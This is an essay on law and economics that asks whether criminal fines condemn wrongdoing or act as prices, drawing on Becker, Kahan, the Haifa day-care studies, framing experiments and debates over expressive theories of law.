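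According to the review of his 1984 article in the Cato Institute's archive, Cooter recommended prices when officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity there should be, and sanctions when they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm. By his classification, strict liability in civil law works as a price, since a firm pays for the damage it causes however careful it was. Liability for negligence works as a sanction, since the firm pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. This fits Feinberg's observation that people will accept strict liability when the penalty is only a fine.

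A jump in cost is not the same as blame. Some taxes also jump at a threshold, and people plan to stay below it without thinking that anyone above it has done wrong. In Cooter's account, a sanction differs from such a tax because it enforces a social judgment about what people may do, and a wrong is more serious the more disrespect the wrongdoer shows for that judgment.

The jump also has to be large enough to deter people. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, advised lawyers to look at the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences of breaking it. Cooter observes that such a man sees every sanction as a price and will break the law if the price is too low.

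### A factory that compares costs

Suppose a factory can save $10 million by dumping toxic waste illegally, and regulators catch one in four factories that do this. If caught, the factory pays the fine but keeps the saving. Its manager is a bad man in Holmes's sense and is indifferent to risk. Becker's condition gives the following results.

| | Fine of $30 million | Fine of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
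| Saving from dumping | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected fine (a quarter of the full fine) | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Expected result of dumping | Gain of $2.5 million | Loss of $2.5 million |

A $30 million fine is three times what the factory saves, but dumping is still profitable on average. The manager will stop only if the fine is above $40 million, so a $50 million fine would deter him.

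The larger fine gives him a stronger reason to treat the waste, but the same kind of reason as before. If the state had sold permits to dump for $12.5 million, he would have made the same calculation and not bought one, and nobody would think he had come to see dumping as wrong. So if a $30 million fine fails to condemn dumping, raising it by $20 million doesn't condemn dumping merely by making it unprofitable.

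Delay can also undo the deterrent effect. The factory saves money at once, while a fine may come years later. In Cooter's model of wrongdoing, a rational person discounts a later punishment before comparing it with an immediate benefit. Cooter uses 7% to illustrate the discount. If the manager applies that discount for each year of delay, an expected fine of $12.5 million counts for less than $10 million once payment is more than about 3.3 years away, and he would go back to dumping.

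The manager could also try to avoid being caught. *Preventing Crime by Reforming Corporations Rather than Fining Them*, a paper that proposes abolishing criminal fines for corporations, warns that firms facing fines can invest in concealing misconduct instead of avoiding it. If the manager could reduce the chance of detection to one in ten by spending $1 million on false records, his expected fine would be $5 million and dumping would make him $4 million on average. A manager who thought dumping was wrong would have no reason to do this calculation. Cooter cites evidence from social psychologists that people obey the law more from internalised respect than from fear of punishment. If people come to see a fine as a price, the law may lose some of that respect, though whether fines have this effect is a separate question.

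### Whether the verdict is enough

A criminal fine follows a conviction, so one can agree that the public wants crime condemned but deny that the sentence has to condemn it. In Feinberg's example of the five clerks, the verdict cleared the innocent clerks whatever sentence the thief received. Similarly, a court could convict the factory, describe what the waste did to people downstream, and then impose a fine because fines are cheap to impose.

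Kahan could answer that a sentence may undermine the verdict. If a judge called a murder monstrous and then fined the murderer $50, people would doubt that the judge meant it. But a $200 fine for shoplifting doesn't contradict the verdict. A verdict alone can probably express enough blame for minor crimes, but it becomes less convincing as the crime gets worse, and Kahan was interested in crimes for which Americans expect prison. The objection also doesn't apply when a regulator fines a company without a conviction, because there is no verdict to express blame.

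Still, the objection weakens the premise about money. *Shaming Punishments* accepts that nobody mistakes a fine for a price when it comes with a prison term. The money is the same with or without the prison term, so its meaning must depend partly on what comes with it. If a prison term can make clear that a fine condemns, a solemn conviction might do so too.

The example of the conscript raises a similar problem. Americans know that soldiers live under orders in barracks, but they still see prison as a disgrace, so it is unclear why paying for groceries should stop them from seeing a fine as one. Kahan's best answer is probably that few people become soldiers but everybody buys things, so people think first of buying when money changes hands. That is plausible, but it only makes a fine ambiguous, and an ambiguous penalty can still condemn if the court makes its meaning clear.

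### Very large sums

Courts sometimes use money to express outrage. In an American civil case, a jury may award punitive damages on top of compensation if the defendant's conduct was especially bad. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argues that courts express anger and indignation through both speech and punishment. He argues that these displays signal commitment and help people form the same expectations about how others will behave, in situations where more than one pattern of behaviour could become established. On this view, a huge award can help a community declare that it will not tolerate something.

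This shows that money can accompany condemnation, and perhaps strengthen it, but not that the amount condemns by itself. Suppose one factory pays $50 million in compensation after an accidental leak, and another pays $50 million in punitive damages because it dumped waste on purpose. The public will blame the second factory more because a jury found that it had behaved outrageously.

An unusually large fine might still convey something by comparison. If courts normally fine factories $1 million for dumping, a fine of $50 million suggests that this case was much worse. But a fine may also be large because offenders are hard to catch. If regulators caught every dumper, any fine above $10 million would deter the factory. Someone who reads about a $50 million fine can't tell from the amount whether it reflects the court's outrage or a shortage of inspectors.

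A legislature could reduce this confusion by making the fine depend on the offender's state of mind. Suppose the law imposed $5 million for an accidental spill and $50 million for deliberately dumping the same waste. The harm is the same, so it could not explain the difference. Some of the difference might reflect the cost of catching people who hide what they do, but the blame would be fairly clear if a court explained that the fine was higher because the manager chose to dump the waste.

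### Countries that fine people for serious crimes

In an older survey, *Fines and Day Fines*, Hillsman found that fines were the most common sentence for most crimes in Western Europe, including crimes that were not trivial. In some countries, national policy made them the main alternative to prison. If fines could not condemn, one might expect every country to reserve them for trivial offences. American courts used fines more than people realised, but rarely as the only penalty for a serious crime or a repeat offender.

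Many of these countries use day fines. The court sets a number of days according to how serious the offence is, then multiplies that number by an amount based on what the offender earns in a day. For a 30-day fine, a cashier assessed at $80 a day pays $2,400, and an executive assessed at $4,000 a day pays $120,000. Schierenbeck (2018), in *The Constitutionality of Income-Based Fines*, argues that the usual American system traps poor offenders in debt and jail while rich ones break the law with no real financial consequence, and fails to encourage respect for the law.

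Day fines may also look less like prices, because prices don't usually depend on the buyer's income. Rich and poor offenders receive the same number of days for the same offence, so the public can see how seriously the court took it without comparing sums of money. A rich man who pays a flat $200 may feel that he got the offence cheaply, but he would find it harder to feel that way about losing a month's income.

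These practices don't prove that Europeans regard fines as strong condemnation. They may care less about condemnation, or they may think the conviction condemns enough. Kahan's premises are also about American culture, so he could accept that other societies have different conventions. But he can't claim that a fine must mean a price wherever people use money. If the convention differs between countries that all use money, it could also change in the United States.

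The American evidence also supports the argument only in part. *Shaming Punishments* says that federal courts impose large fines almost exclusively as supplements to prison. Martin (2012), in a dissertation on money as a criminal penalty, analysed the likelihood and severity of fines and prison terms in federal sentencing. The results suggest that courts use monetary penalties both in addition to prison and in place of it. This does not refute Kahan, since a judge may impose a fine that the public dislikes, but American law does not treat the two penalties as completely separate.

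### Prison as a cost of doing business

Offenders can treat prison as a price too, as Becker pointed out. A drug dealer may accept the risk of two years in prison as part of his trade. Holmes's bad man would weigh a prison term against his profits, just as the factory's manager weighs fines. If a penalty fails to condemn whenever the offender treats it as a price, no penalty condemns such people, and fines are no worse than prison in that respect.

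Kahan can avoid this objection because his argument is about what the public sees. People don't ordinarily buy things with time in prison. When a drug dealer calculates that dealing is worth two years in prison, his neighbours still see a convicted man locked up, and few will think he has bought the right to sell drugs.

Unlike a prison sentence, a fine can also fall on someone other than the offender. A parent can pay a son's fine, and an employer might pay an employee's. According to *Preventing Crime by Reforming Corporations Rather than Fining Them*, the effect of a corporate fine spreads across everyone with a stake in the company, which is one reason it fails to deter the individuals inside. Blame can't be transferred this way. If the manager ordered the dumping and the shareholders paid the $50 million, the public could reasonably wonder whom the court had condemned.

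### What survives

The objections leave Kahan with the weaker premise that a payment does not convey blame by itself. A fine therefore condemns only if something else makes the blame clear, such as the verdict, the judge's reasons or a visible link between the amount and the offender's guilt. This premise can explain why a fine might look like a price when it replaces an expected prison term, but it doesn't support the general claim that fines can't condemn.

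Kahan's explanation of American politics is also less secure than the premise. *Shaming Punishments* argues that ignorance can't explain why the public rejected alternatives to prison, because experts had been arguing for them for nearly two decades. But voters might have understood the experts and not believed their claims about deterrence. They might also have wanted burglars off the streets for a while, or disliked a system in which the rich could pay and the poor could not. People would oppose fines for any of these reasons even if they had no doubt that a fine condemns.

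The weaker premise does imply something testable about how people would react to the factory. Suppose the factory loses $50 million in one of two ways. In one, a court convicts it of deliberate dumping, and the judge explains in public why the fine is so high. In the other, it pays a regulator under a settlement that contains no admission and no reasons. A manager who cares only about money should respond to both in the same way. If Kahan is right about social meaning, the public should be much more likely to see the settlement as payment for permission. Researchers ran such a test in a well-known study of day-care centres that began to fine parents for arriving late.

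## Experiments on what people take fines and other punishments to say

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. The contract parents signed gave the opening hours but mentioned no consequence for lateness. The parents were in roughly the position of a factory that pays under a settlement, since nobody convicted them or explained why lateness was wrong.

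For four weeks the researchers only recorded late arrivals. They then picked six of the ten centres at random to introduce a fine, and the other four never had one. Managers at the six centres posted a notice on the bulletin board saying that parents would be fined 10 shekels, about $2.70, for every child still there after 4:10. The only reason given was that some parents had been coming late. Parents paid the fine to the owner at the end of the month, on top of the usual fee of 1,400 shekels, and the teacher who had stayed behind got nothing extra. A parent with one child who was late once a week would have paid about 40 shekels more a month. At the start of week 17 the managers cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept recording late arrivals for another four weeks.

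| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (before the fine) | Weeks 5–16 (during the fine) | Weeks 17–20 (after the fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late pick-ups, slightly fewer than before. The number then climbed for a few weeks and settled at about double the original level. All six centres had more late parents at the end of the study than at the beginning. The increase after the fine began was far too large to be due to chance, but the small further rise after it ended could have been.

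### A price, or news about the manager

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations. The one in their title is that parents had seen the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour, and had limited their lateness so as not to exploit her. The fine turned her time into something they could buy, with no need to feel guilty about how much they bought. Ten shekels was also close to the going rate for the extra half-hour, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came after 4:30.

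The other explanation assumes that parents care only about their own interests. Before the fine, they don't know what a manager will do if they are late too often. She might be strict and expel the child, or she might be mild and charge at most a small sum. Parents therefore keep their lateness just below the level at which a strict manager would act. A manager who introduces a 10-shekel fine reveals that she is mild, because a strict one would have expelled a child. Parents who value the extra time at more than 10 shekels can now be late as often as they like. Cancelling the fine makes no difference, since they already know that nothing worse will happen.

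Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not refute either explanation. The explanation based on the manager's mildness seems to fit the last four weeks better, when parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed, exactly as it predicts. The price explanation needs an extra assumption to account for this, that people who have once bought something go on treating it as a commodity even when it is free.

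To support the price explanation, the researchers cited another of their experiments. They paid people 60 shekels to take part, then gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. People who earned an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than people who were not told of any bonus. Mentioning the bonus apparently changed what people thought they were doing, though the experiment did not involve punishment.

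Which explanation is right matters to Kahan's argument. If parents felt they were paying for extra time, the fine weakened their sense that lateness was wrong. If they only learned that the manager was lenient, they may never have thought lateness was wrong, and a feeble reprimand might have had the same effect. The researchers inferred what parents thought from their arrival times, which can't show which explanation is right.

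They also did not claim that every fine would backfire, and they expected a very large one to keep all the parents punctual. Many American centres charge bigger fees that rise with the length of the delay, and few parents there seemed to be late, judging from casual observation.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reported a follow-up with ten centres over 18 weeks. Six introduced the same 10-shekel fine, and the other four served as a comparison. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested some changes to the design, and the managers agreed to let him call them to check what had happened. Late arrivals rose again after the fine began. This time they rose further after it ended, and the second rise was statistically significant.

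The follow-up recorded each family separately, unlike the first study. Lateness increased most among the families who had been late most often at the start. This fits both explanations, because the parents who most needed extra time had the most to gain both from buying it and from learning that it was safe to take.

Other researchers got a different result in 2020, when they described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine and would return to their old habits once it was removed. Responses to a parallel survey about declaring income for tax followed the same pattern. The researchers also asked about people's reasons and found very little sign that fines had displaced their sense of obligation.

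One reason to trust the field studies more on what people do is that parents in Haifa had to leave work on time, while survey respondents only had to say they would be punctual. But the survey is better evidence of what people were thinking, and it doesn't support the price explanation. The famous result also comes from two sets of ten centres in one country, with the same two researchers and the same small fine. It shows that a fine can increase the conduct it is meant to discourage, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

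### Wording and publicity

If a payment doesn't make blame clear by itself, changing the explanation given with it should change how people respond. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014) tested this in *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively*, with people who had signed up for an experiment. Anyone who arrived more than 15 minutes late would lose their £2 payment for taking part. Some people read that latecomers would forfeit the money because they cause large inconveniences. Others read that late arrivals could cost the project money and that the forfeited £2 would help compensate for this.

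About 80% of the people who read the first version were on time, compared with 60% of those who read the second. Only the first version, which the researchers called retributive, made people more punctual than having no fine. A fine improved punctuality when the researchers said they would collect it publicly, but not when they said they would do so in private.

On Becker's theory, the wording should have made no difference because the fine was £2 in both cases. In a second study, Kurz and colleagues asked people to judge lateness in imagined situations. They concluded that the retributive fine worked better because it was less likely to undermine people's belief that lateness is wrong. So the right wording may preserve blame that people already attach to an act. It is less clear whether wording could create blame for an act they had thought harmless.

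The two notices also differed in more than blame. The retributive one described the inconvenience as large, so its readers may have learned that lateness does more harm than they had thought. The effect of publicity is open to a similar doubt, because paying in front of others is embarrassing, and the embarrassment is a burden on top of the £2.

The psychologists Laetitia Mulder and Eric van Dijk studied guilt more directly by asking public library clients about fines for overdue books. Some clients read that the fine paid for the extra borrowing time, making it a kind of levy, and others read that it was meant to discourage people from keeping books too long. Clients who returned books late felt guiltier and more ashamed than punctual ones only when they had read that the fine was meant to discourage lateness.

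In an earlier experiment, from 2008, Mulder had people play a game in which they could give money to their group or keep it. Mulder told some of them that punishments for not giving were common in such games, and others that rewards for giving were common, but nobody was actually punished or rewarded. Those who had heard about punishments gave more and expressed more moral concern about the decision. Since they had no penalty to fear, deterrence can't easily explain the difference. The experiment shows that people can take the existence of a penalty as evidence that something is wrong, but not that a fine would have the same effect as other punishments.

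### Size and trust

People seem to treat the size of a fine as a guide to blame, although in principle it is a poor one. In three experiments, Mulder, Verboon and de Cremer (2009), *Sanctions and moral judgments*, found that severe sanctions led people to judge rule-breaking more harshly, and to disapprove more of rule-breakers, than mild ones did. For example, when players in a game faced a fine for refusing to cooperate, a moderately large fine produced more moral disapproval than a small one.

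In another experiment, students read about the sanction for cheating in an exam. Some read that cheaters received an inconsequential rebuke, and others that cheaters were removed from the exam and expelled if they cheated again. The severe sanction made students disapprove of cheating more, but only if they trusted the institution. Mulder and colleagues take this to mean that people adopt an authority's moral judgment when they believe it is sincere. A student who thinks the university only wants to protect its reputation has no reason to treat its penalties as moral guidance.

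In the exam experiment, students who read about a rebuke, which is almost entirely censure, disapproved of cheating less than those who read about expulsion. This is some evidence for the view of Primoratz and Wringe that people take condemnation more seriously when hard treatment comes with it, which would be a reason for the state not to condemn people in words alone. Expulsion isn't a fine, though, and harsher punishment probably strengthens disapproval only up to a point. In a 2005 study of copyright law, Ben Depoorter and Sven Vanneste found that excessive penalties weakened the belief that copying music is wrong.

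Kenworthey Bilz's experiments, published in 2016, tested the factual part of Jean Hampton's theory, that punishing a wrongdoer restores the standing his victim seemed to lose. Bilz found that people saw a victim as having higher standing when the offender was punished than when he was not. This does not answer Dolinko's moral objection. The finding is also about punishment in general, and a token fine might fail to raise a victim's standing, or even lower it by suggesting that the court thinks she is worth little.

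### Fines against other costs of equal size

Fines usually differ from other punishments in how much they hurt, which makes it difficult to tell whether people are responding to the burden or to its meaning. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018), in *Hard labor in the lab*, held the burden constant. They had 146 people in Vienna do a tedious task, dragging 96 sliders on a screen to exactly the middle of their lines, and then found out how much each person would pay to avoid doing it again. Next, each person could steal up to €5 from another participant. The punishment for one group was to repeat the task, and for the other it was a fine equal to what each person would have paid to avoid it, which averaged €1.72.

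The researchers also varied the chances of punishment for thieves and for people who took nothing. Under a severe procedure, thieves had a 90% chance of being punished and people who took nothing had a 50% chance. Under a lenient procedure, the chances were 50% and 10%. Stealing therefore raised the risk of punishment by 40 percentage points in both cases.

| Proportion of people who stole | No punishment | Lenient procedure | Severe procedure |
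|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened with a fine | 66% | 57% | 56% |
| Threatened with tedious work | 75% | 63% | 49% |

Rizzolli and Tremewan found that 30% of the participants stole when there was no punishment but didn't steal when they faced work under the severe procedure. For each of the other combinations of punishment and procedure, the figure was 16% or 17%. The researchers suggest that fines and lenient procedures convey less condemnation. Nobody else could see who was doing the slider task, so public shame can't explain the result.

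This evidence against fines is fairly weak. Under the lenient procedure, the threat of work deterred stealing no better than the threat of a fine. Under the severe procedure it deterred more, but with the usual statistical controls the difference is not significant at the conventional level. The group threatened with work also happened to include more people who stole when there was no punishment, so the threat had more people to deter.

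Surprisingly, the fines deterred some people. Someone who took €5, got caught and paid the average fine was still €3.28 better off, so on Becker's theory almost everyone willing to steal should have kept stealing. Those who stopped may have taken even a small fine as a sign that stealing was wrong, or they may just have disliked being punished.

*Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) compared two payments of the same size that differed only in when they seemed to be due. Participants in an online game could take money from another player. Some had to pay before they could take anything, as with a permit fee, and others paid afterwards, as with a fine. The fee significantly reduced the total amount taken, but the fine did not. If people read a fee as permission and a fine as blame, the fine should have discouraged them more.

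Both payments made people less likely to take money but led those who did to take more. This increase remained after Teixeira accounted for the possibility that they were only recovering the cost of the penalty. When there was a penalty, participants expected fewer people to take money but thought it was more appropriate to take a large amount. A payment can apparently discourage people from doing something while making those who still do it feel entitled to do more of it.

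These beliefs did not explain why the fee worked better than the fine. Perhaps having to pay first makes people stop and think about the cost. The result is a problem for the view that the form of a payment settles its meaning. However, the game did not include an official telling people that they had broken a rule, as happens with fines in ordinary life.

### How ordinary people sentence

Lateness and small thefts in a laboratory are much less serious than the crimes for which, according to Kahan, the public will accept no substitute for prison. Some newspaper coverage fits his view. When the actress Felicity Huffman received 14 days in prison, a $30,000 fine, 250 hours of community service and a year of supervised release, the New York Times put only the 14 days in its headline. In *Alternative punishments*, Mott and Solomon (2024) use this example to show how much attention prison gets,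 but their evidence suggests that ordinary people think differently when they choose a sentence themselves.

Earlier researchers had asked people to rank punishments by severity. In a 1978 study by Leslie Sebba, participants thought a $250 fine was harsher than a month in prison. They did not think a $50,000 fine was harsher than 200 months in prison, so fines seemed less severe relative to prison as both increased. One group ranked the $50,000 fine as about equal to ten years in prison. Harlow, Darley and Robinson also asked people to compare prison terms with other sanctions in 1995, but did not find a similar pattern. Mott and Solomon point out that the 1995 study tested much smaller fines and shorter prison terms, so the two results are hard to compare.

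A ranking of this kind measures hard treatment. Someone could think that losing $50,000 is as bad as ten years in prison and still see it as much less of a disgrace. Robert McFatter came closer to Kahan's question in 1982 by asking which sentences were appropriate for particular crimes. His participants preferred some fines and terms of probation to a short prison sentence, even for rape and murder. But they may have preferred a heavy fine only because a few months in prison seemed absurdly little for a murderer, without thinking that the fine was adequate either.

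Mott and Solomon therefore let some participants combine punishments. Participants read about four common types of federal crime and chose a sentence for each. One group could impose only prison, while the other could also impose supervised release, fines and community service. The group with more options chose significantly less prison, which suggests that people think other sanctions can stand in for some prison time. They replaced prison with supervised release almost one for one, and also imposed substantial amounts of the other sanctions.

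The researchers then compared these choices with the sentences federal judges had given in similar real cases. Laypeople imposed far larger fines and more hours of community service than the judges did, and matched both more closely to the seriousness of the crime. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the public sees fines as irrelevant. It would also be odd for people to demand larger fines for worse crimes if they saw a fine only as payment for permission to offend, although a price can also rise with the harm.

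Mott and Solomon conclude that judges, more than the public, regard fines and community service as no substitute for prison. The gap could have other explanations. Judges sentence real people, many of whom could not pay a large fine, while study participants don't have to collect the money. Federal guidelines also warn judges that community service of more than 400 hours burdens the probation office.

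Some details of the study fit Kahan's view. The sanction that replaced prison most directly was supervised release, which restricts a person's liberty, and he had said that Americans condemn by taking liberty away. Participants could also add a fine to a prison term, and he never denied that a fine can condemn when combined with prison. The study is good evidence that people will accept less prison when other punishments are available, but weaker evidence that they would accept a fine alone for a serious crime.

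Kahan may still be right that a fine can't replace prison for the worst offences, but the experiments contradict the claim that fines never condemn. People felt guilty about overdue books when they thought the fine was meant to discourage late returns, and people were more punctual when they expected to pay in public for the inconvenience they caused. A fine seems to condemn when people know it is a response to wrongdoing, others can see it, it is large enough to take seriously, and it comes from an authority they trust. The Haifa fine, by contrast, was small and private, and arrived with the monthly bill.

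## Who decides what a penalty means: objections to expressive theories of law

The day-care, library and laboratory studies all tested whether the meaning of a penalty affects what people do or feel. Supporters of expressive theories of law usually claim more than this, and they often treat three separate claims as one.

1. Laws and penalties have meanings.
2. Those meanings change how people behave.
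3. Those meanings help to make a law right or wrong, whatever effects they have.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the claim about behaviour but is doubtful about the moral one. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), he lists ways in which legal statements might change social norms, but argues that legislatures should not make a statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. Matthew Adler, in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), quotes Sunstein's example of emissions trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute. Some people object that trading treats clean air as an ordinary good with a price, but Sunstein does not think this is a good objection if trading saves billions of dollars and protects the environment equally well.

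### Meaning by a public standard

Adler rejects the moral claim. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes defended it against him in the same law review issue, under the same main title, *Expressive Theories of Law*. They hold that an act expresses an attitude when it manifests the attitude in a form that people can recognise. Nobody has to intend a message. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, even though she wants to hide it. Nobody has to feel the attitude either. If legislators deny black citizens the vote only to please white constituents, the law expresses contempt even if no legislator feels any.

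In this theory, people express attitudes through the reasons they act on. Someone who stays away from his mother's hospital bed because he has a contagious illness is considerate, but if he stays away to spare himself some unpleasantness, he is callous. The act is the same in both cases. Avoiding unpleasantness is a good reason not to watch television, but he is wrong to treat it as a reason not to visit his mother. Anderson and Pildes therefore write expressive rules in the form "take (or do not take) goal *G* as a reason for doing *A*". Such rules work like grammar, which limits how people speak without giving them something to talk about. Consequences still matter, because a person who ignores what happens to others doesn't care about them in the right way.

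Neither the person who acts nor the person affected decides what an act means. A white hotel guest who hands his car keys to a black man near the door, without noticing the man's business suit, has insulted him, even if the guest sincerely protests that he meant no offence. In *City of Memphis v. Greene*, black residents challenging a barrier that closed an all-white neighbourhood to through traffic testified that it humiliated them, but the Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose. Anderson and Pildes do not say whether the Court was right about the barrier, but they agree that the residents' feelings could not settle the question.

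Even general opinion can be mistaken about what an act means. American men used to compliment female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this was respectful. Anderson and Pildes argue that the compliments were insulting before most people noticed, because they broke the rules of professional conduct that men followed with one another. On their account, a community may fail to recognise what an act means, but it must be able to recognise it by examining its own practices and history carefully enough.

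All this assumes that a state can have attitudes. Anderson and Pildes borrow the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, on which a group has an attitude when its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body. The residents of a street might all dislike one neighbour but agree that their block association will ignore personal dislikes. The association can then be friendly to him even though none of its members is. Similarly, a state could condemn a crime that some of its officials privately don't mind.

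In *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, Koppelman (2001) thinks this requirement is too strict. A law that passed only because many legislators were separately prejudiced is objectionable even if they never jointly committed themselves to racism. It also makes no sense to say that a group has jointly committed itself to being thoughtless, though thoughtlessness is one of the attitudes Anderson and Pildes want to criticise.

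### Adler's argument

In his reply to Anderson and Pildes, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler lists four kinds of meaning a law could have. It might have linguistic meaning, as a sentence does. It might be evidence of something, as dark clouds mean rain. It might affect the culture, or it might express an attitude without using language. His argument concerns linguistic meaning, which can come from a convention about what certain words or acts stand for, or from a speaker who wants the audience to recognise what he intends.

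1. A moral consideration depends on linguistic meaning only if all acts without linguistic meaning must come out equal on it.
2. The considerations that seem to matter morally do not pass this test. Take contempt. A city that quietly underfunds the facilities used by a minority may show contempt without saying anything, while a city that quietly repairs a road shows none.
3. A full list of plausible moral considerations contains almost nothing that does pass. Adler starts with the satisfaction of preferences, then adds other accounts of good consequences, moral prohibitions and principles of political morality. Anderson and Pildes note that his one exception is the prohibition on lying.
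4. So linguistic meaning is not morally basic, and a law that seems wrong because of its message must be wrong for some other reason.

Adler uses ordinary harms to explain why it can be wrong for officials to call a group inferior. Its members may lose self-respect, social standing or access to other goods. Whether they do depends on the circumstances, including whether anyone is listening to the officials. Adler explains other cases by rights and motives. In earlier work, Adler had argued that constitutional rights protect people against rules made for impermissible purposes. On this view, a law that classifies people by race without justification violates such a right, and people can recognize the violation without interpreting the law's message.

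Under Adler's view, a law's message can still matter in practice. Koppelman points out that Adler allows judges to use it as a proxy for harm. If official insults have accompanied real subordination for centuries, a rule against such insults may be the best one a court can apply.

### A king whose fines cost nobody anything

Anderson and Pildes answer that Adler has confused expression with communication. They never thought that punishing a crime condemns it the way saying "this crime is wrong" does. Adler accepts that he was discussing something different, and says his article took no position on theories about attitudes that acts express without language. So his argument succeeds against a narrow version of the moral claim, which Anderson and Pildes don't hold. But Adler thinks Kahan's work on punishment does assume that the state should send a linguistic message.

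The broader version still needs a defence. Koppelman cites the legal scholars Steven Smith and Deborah Hellman, who complained that Anderson and Pildes describe expressive wrongs without explaining why they matter in their own right. To test whether they do, he imagines a racist king, Rex, who fines black and Jewish subjects for walking in the parks and issues proclamations about their inferiority. Everyone else thinks Rex is an idiot. A private fund repays the fines and covers any other losses, and nobody's self-esteem or social standing suffers. If only harm matters, Rex's victims have no grounds for complaint.

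Koppelman thinks an insult wrongs people even when it does no damage, because people want and deserve recognition. He cites some tourists who once mistook Thurgood Marshall, the first black justice of the Supreme Court, for a lift operator. Marshall played along and enjoyed telling the story for years. He suffered no obvious distress, but the tourists still had good reason to be embarrassed. Koppelman traces this idea to Rousseau and Hegel, who thought that the desire for recognition was central to human life and that government should turn it into a right.

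Smith objects that if people need respect, disrespect is just one more bad consequence. Koppelman partly agrees, but replies that the wrong to Marshall was complete before anything followed from it. Adler could add respect to his list of goods or rights, but to judge whether an act was disrespectful, he would have to interpret it much as Anderson and Pildes do. The remaining dispute would be mostly about what to call the wrong. None of this shows that the state must make offenders suffer to respect their victims, so Hanna's objection to expressive theories of punishment still stands.

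### A fine meant as blame and taken for a fee

In the earlier example, a court fines a factory $50 million for deliberate dumping. The judge means the fine as blame, but people who live nearby see the factory pay and keep operating, so they take the fine for a fee.

| What settles the meaning | What the fine means |
|---|---|
| The judge's intention | Blame |
| What most people think | A fee |
| The standard of Anderson and Pildes | Whichever fits the community's laws, practices and history better |

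By Anderson and Pildes's standard, the neighbours may be wrong to see the fine as a fee. The law forbids dumping, and the court convicted the factory and punished it for dumping on purpose, all of which supports interpreting the fine as blame. But if the factory pays a similar fine every year and the state includes the money in its budget, the facts start to support the neighbours' interpretation, and the judge has misunderstood the fine.

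Anderson and Pildes's remarks on sentencing complicate this answer. They also write that to condemn someone meaningfully, a state needs a practice that is "socially understood to express condemnation effectively". Large fines seem to fail this requirement if the public sees them as fees, even mistakenly. The two passages are compatible because Anderson and Pildes allow that people can express attitudes badly, as an awkward lover does, so a fine could express blame but do it badly.

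Adler would ask whether the fine stops the dumping, whether it gives the factory what it deserves, and whether it leaves the neighbours worse off. He would not need to decide who is right about its meaning. If other firms conclude from the fine that they may dump waste as long as they pay, the extra waste, rather than the fine's meaning, gives the state a good reason to change it. This is a more practical way to choose a penalty, since it replaces an argument about interpretation with questions that people could investigate.

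Suppose a fine stops a factory from dumping waste and the factory compensates everyone it harmed. The neighbours may still feel that the state put a price on poisoning them. Anderson and Pildes can explain why that would be a serious complaint, but by their standard the neighbours must show that the state actually treated the dumping as something for sale, not just that they feel it did.

### DeFord's dilemma

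In *The Dilemma of Expressive Punishment*, a law student's comment from 2005, William DeFord accepts Kahan's argument that voters will reject punishments that don't condemn. But he also thinks punishments are too ambiguous to convey the messages legislators want. If both points are right, democratic governments must justify punishment by messages they can't control.

DeFord's main example is a Utah state senator's 1990 proposal for longer minimum sentences for crimes committed with two or more other people. The senator wanted to "send a message" to gangs. But DeFord points out that the law was addressed to the judges and prosecutors who had to apply it. Gang members could only learn of it indirectly, perhaps from a newspaper article criticizing it as unfair to poor teenagers. It was also hard to say whose message it was. Under the sentencing guidelines of the time, a legislature set up a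 commission, the commission wrote the rules, a prosecutor chose the charges, and a judge announced a sentence he had little power to change.

It is also unclear what a penalty expresses. No authoritative source defines what five years in prison means, and a fine for theft resembles the act it condemns, since it takes the thief's money. The pattern of sentences may convey something that nobody intended. DeFord cites a study of Maryland's sentencing guidelines, which found that African Americans received sentences 20% longer than white offenders did. Political groups can also disagree about what a penalty means, as Kahan later recognised with shaming.

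DeFord overstates his case when he calls these messages indecipherable. He can't object that unequal sentences express racial inequality unless people can work out what sentences express. And in Mulder and van Dijk's library study, a one-sentence statement about a fine's purpose was enough to change how guilty late borrowers felt. His argument works better against legislators who expect people to understand a penalty's message without explanation. Judges can remove much of the doubt by giving reasons, though the message can still be lost when a prosecutor drops the charge in a plea bargain.

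### Two ways a law can work without a threat

The behavioural claim doesn't depend on who wins the moral argument. In a review of Richard McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the law professor Mitu Gulati writes that first-year students asked why people obey the law always answer first that there are penalties for disobeying. McAdams adds two other explanations, coordination and information.

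A law can guide behavior by creating a focal point, an outcome that stands out and that people therefore expect one another to choose. Suppose two drivers approach a junction at the same time. Each would like to go first but would rather give way than crash, so they need to form the same expectation about who will stop. A yield sign gives them one. The driver who faces it expects the other to keep going, so he stops, even if there are no police nearby. This explanation is much less useful for theft, because a thief and his victim are not trying to coordinate.

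People can also learn from a law what others think. Elected politicians have good reason to find out what voters disapprove of. If they ban smoking in restaurants, a smoker may conclude that other diners mind the smoke more than he had realised, or that it is more dangerous. He may then stop smoking there to avoid dirty looks, even if he never expects a fine. The parents in Haifa may similarly have learned from the 10-shekel fine that coming late was less serious than they had thought.

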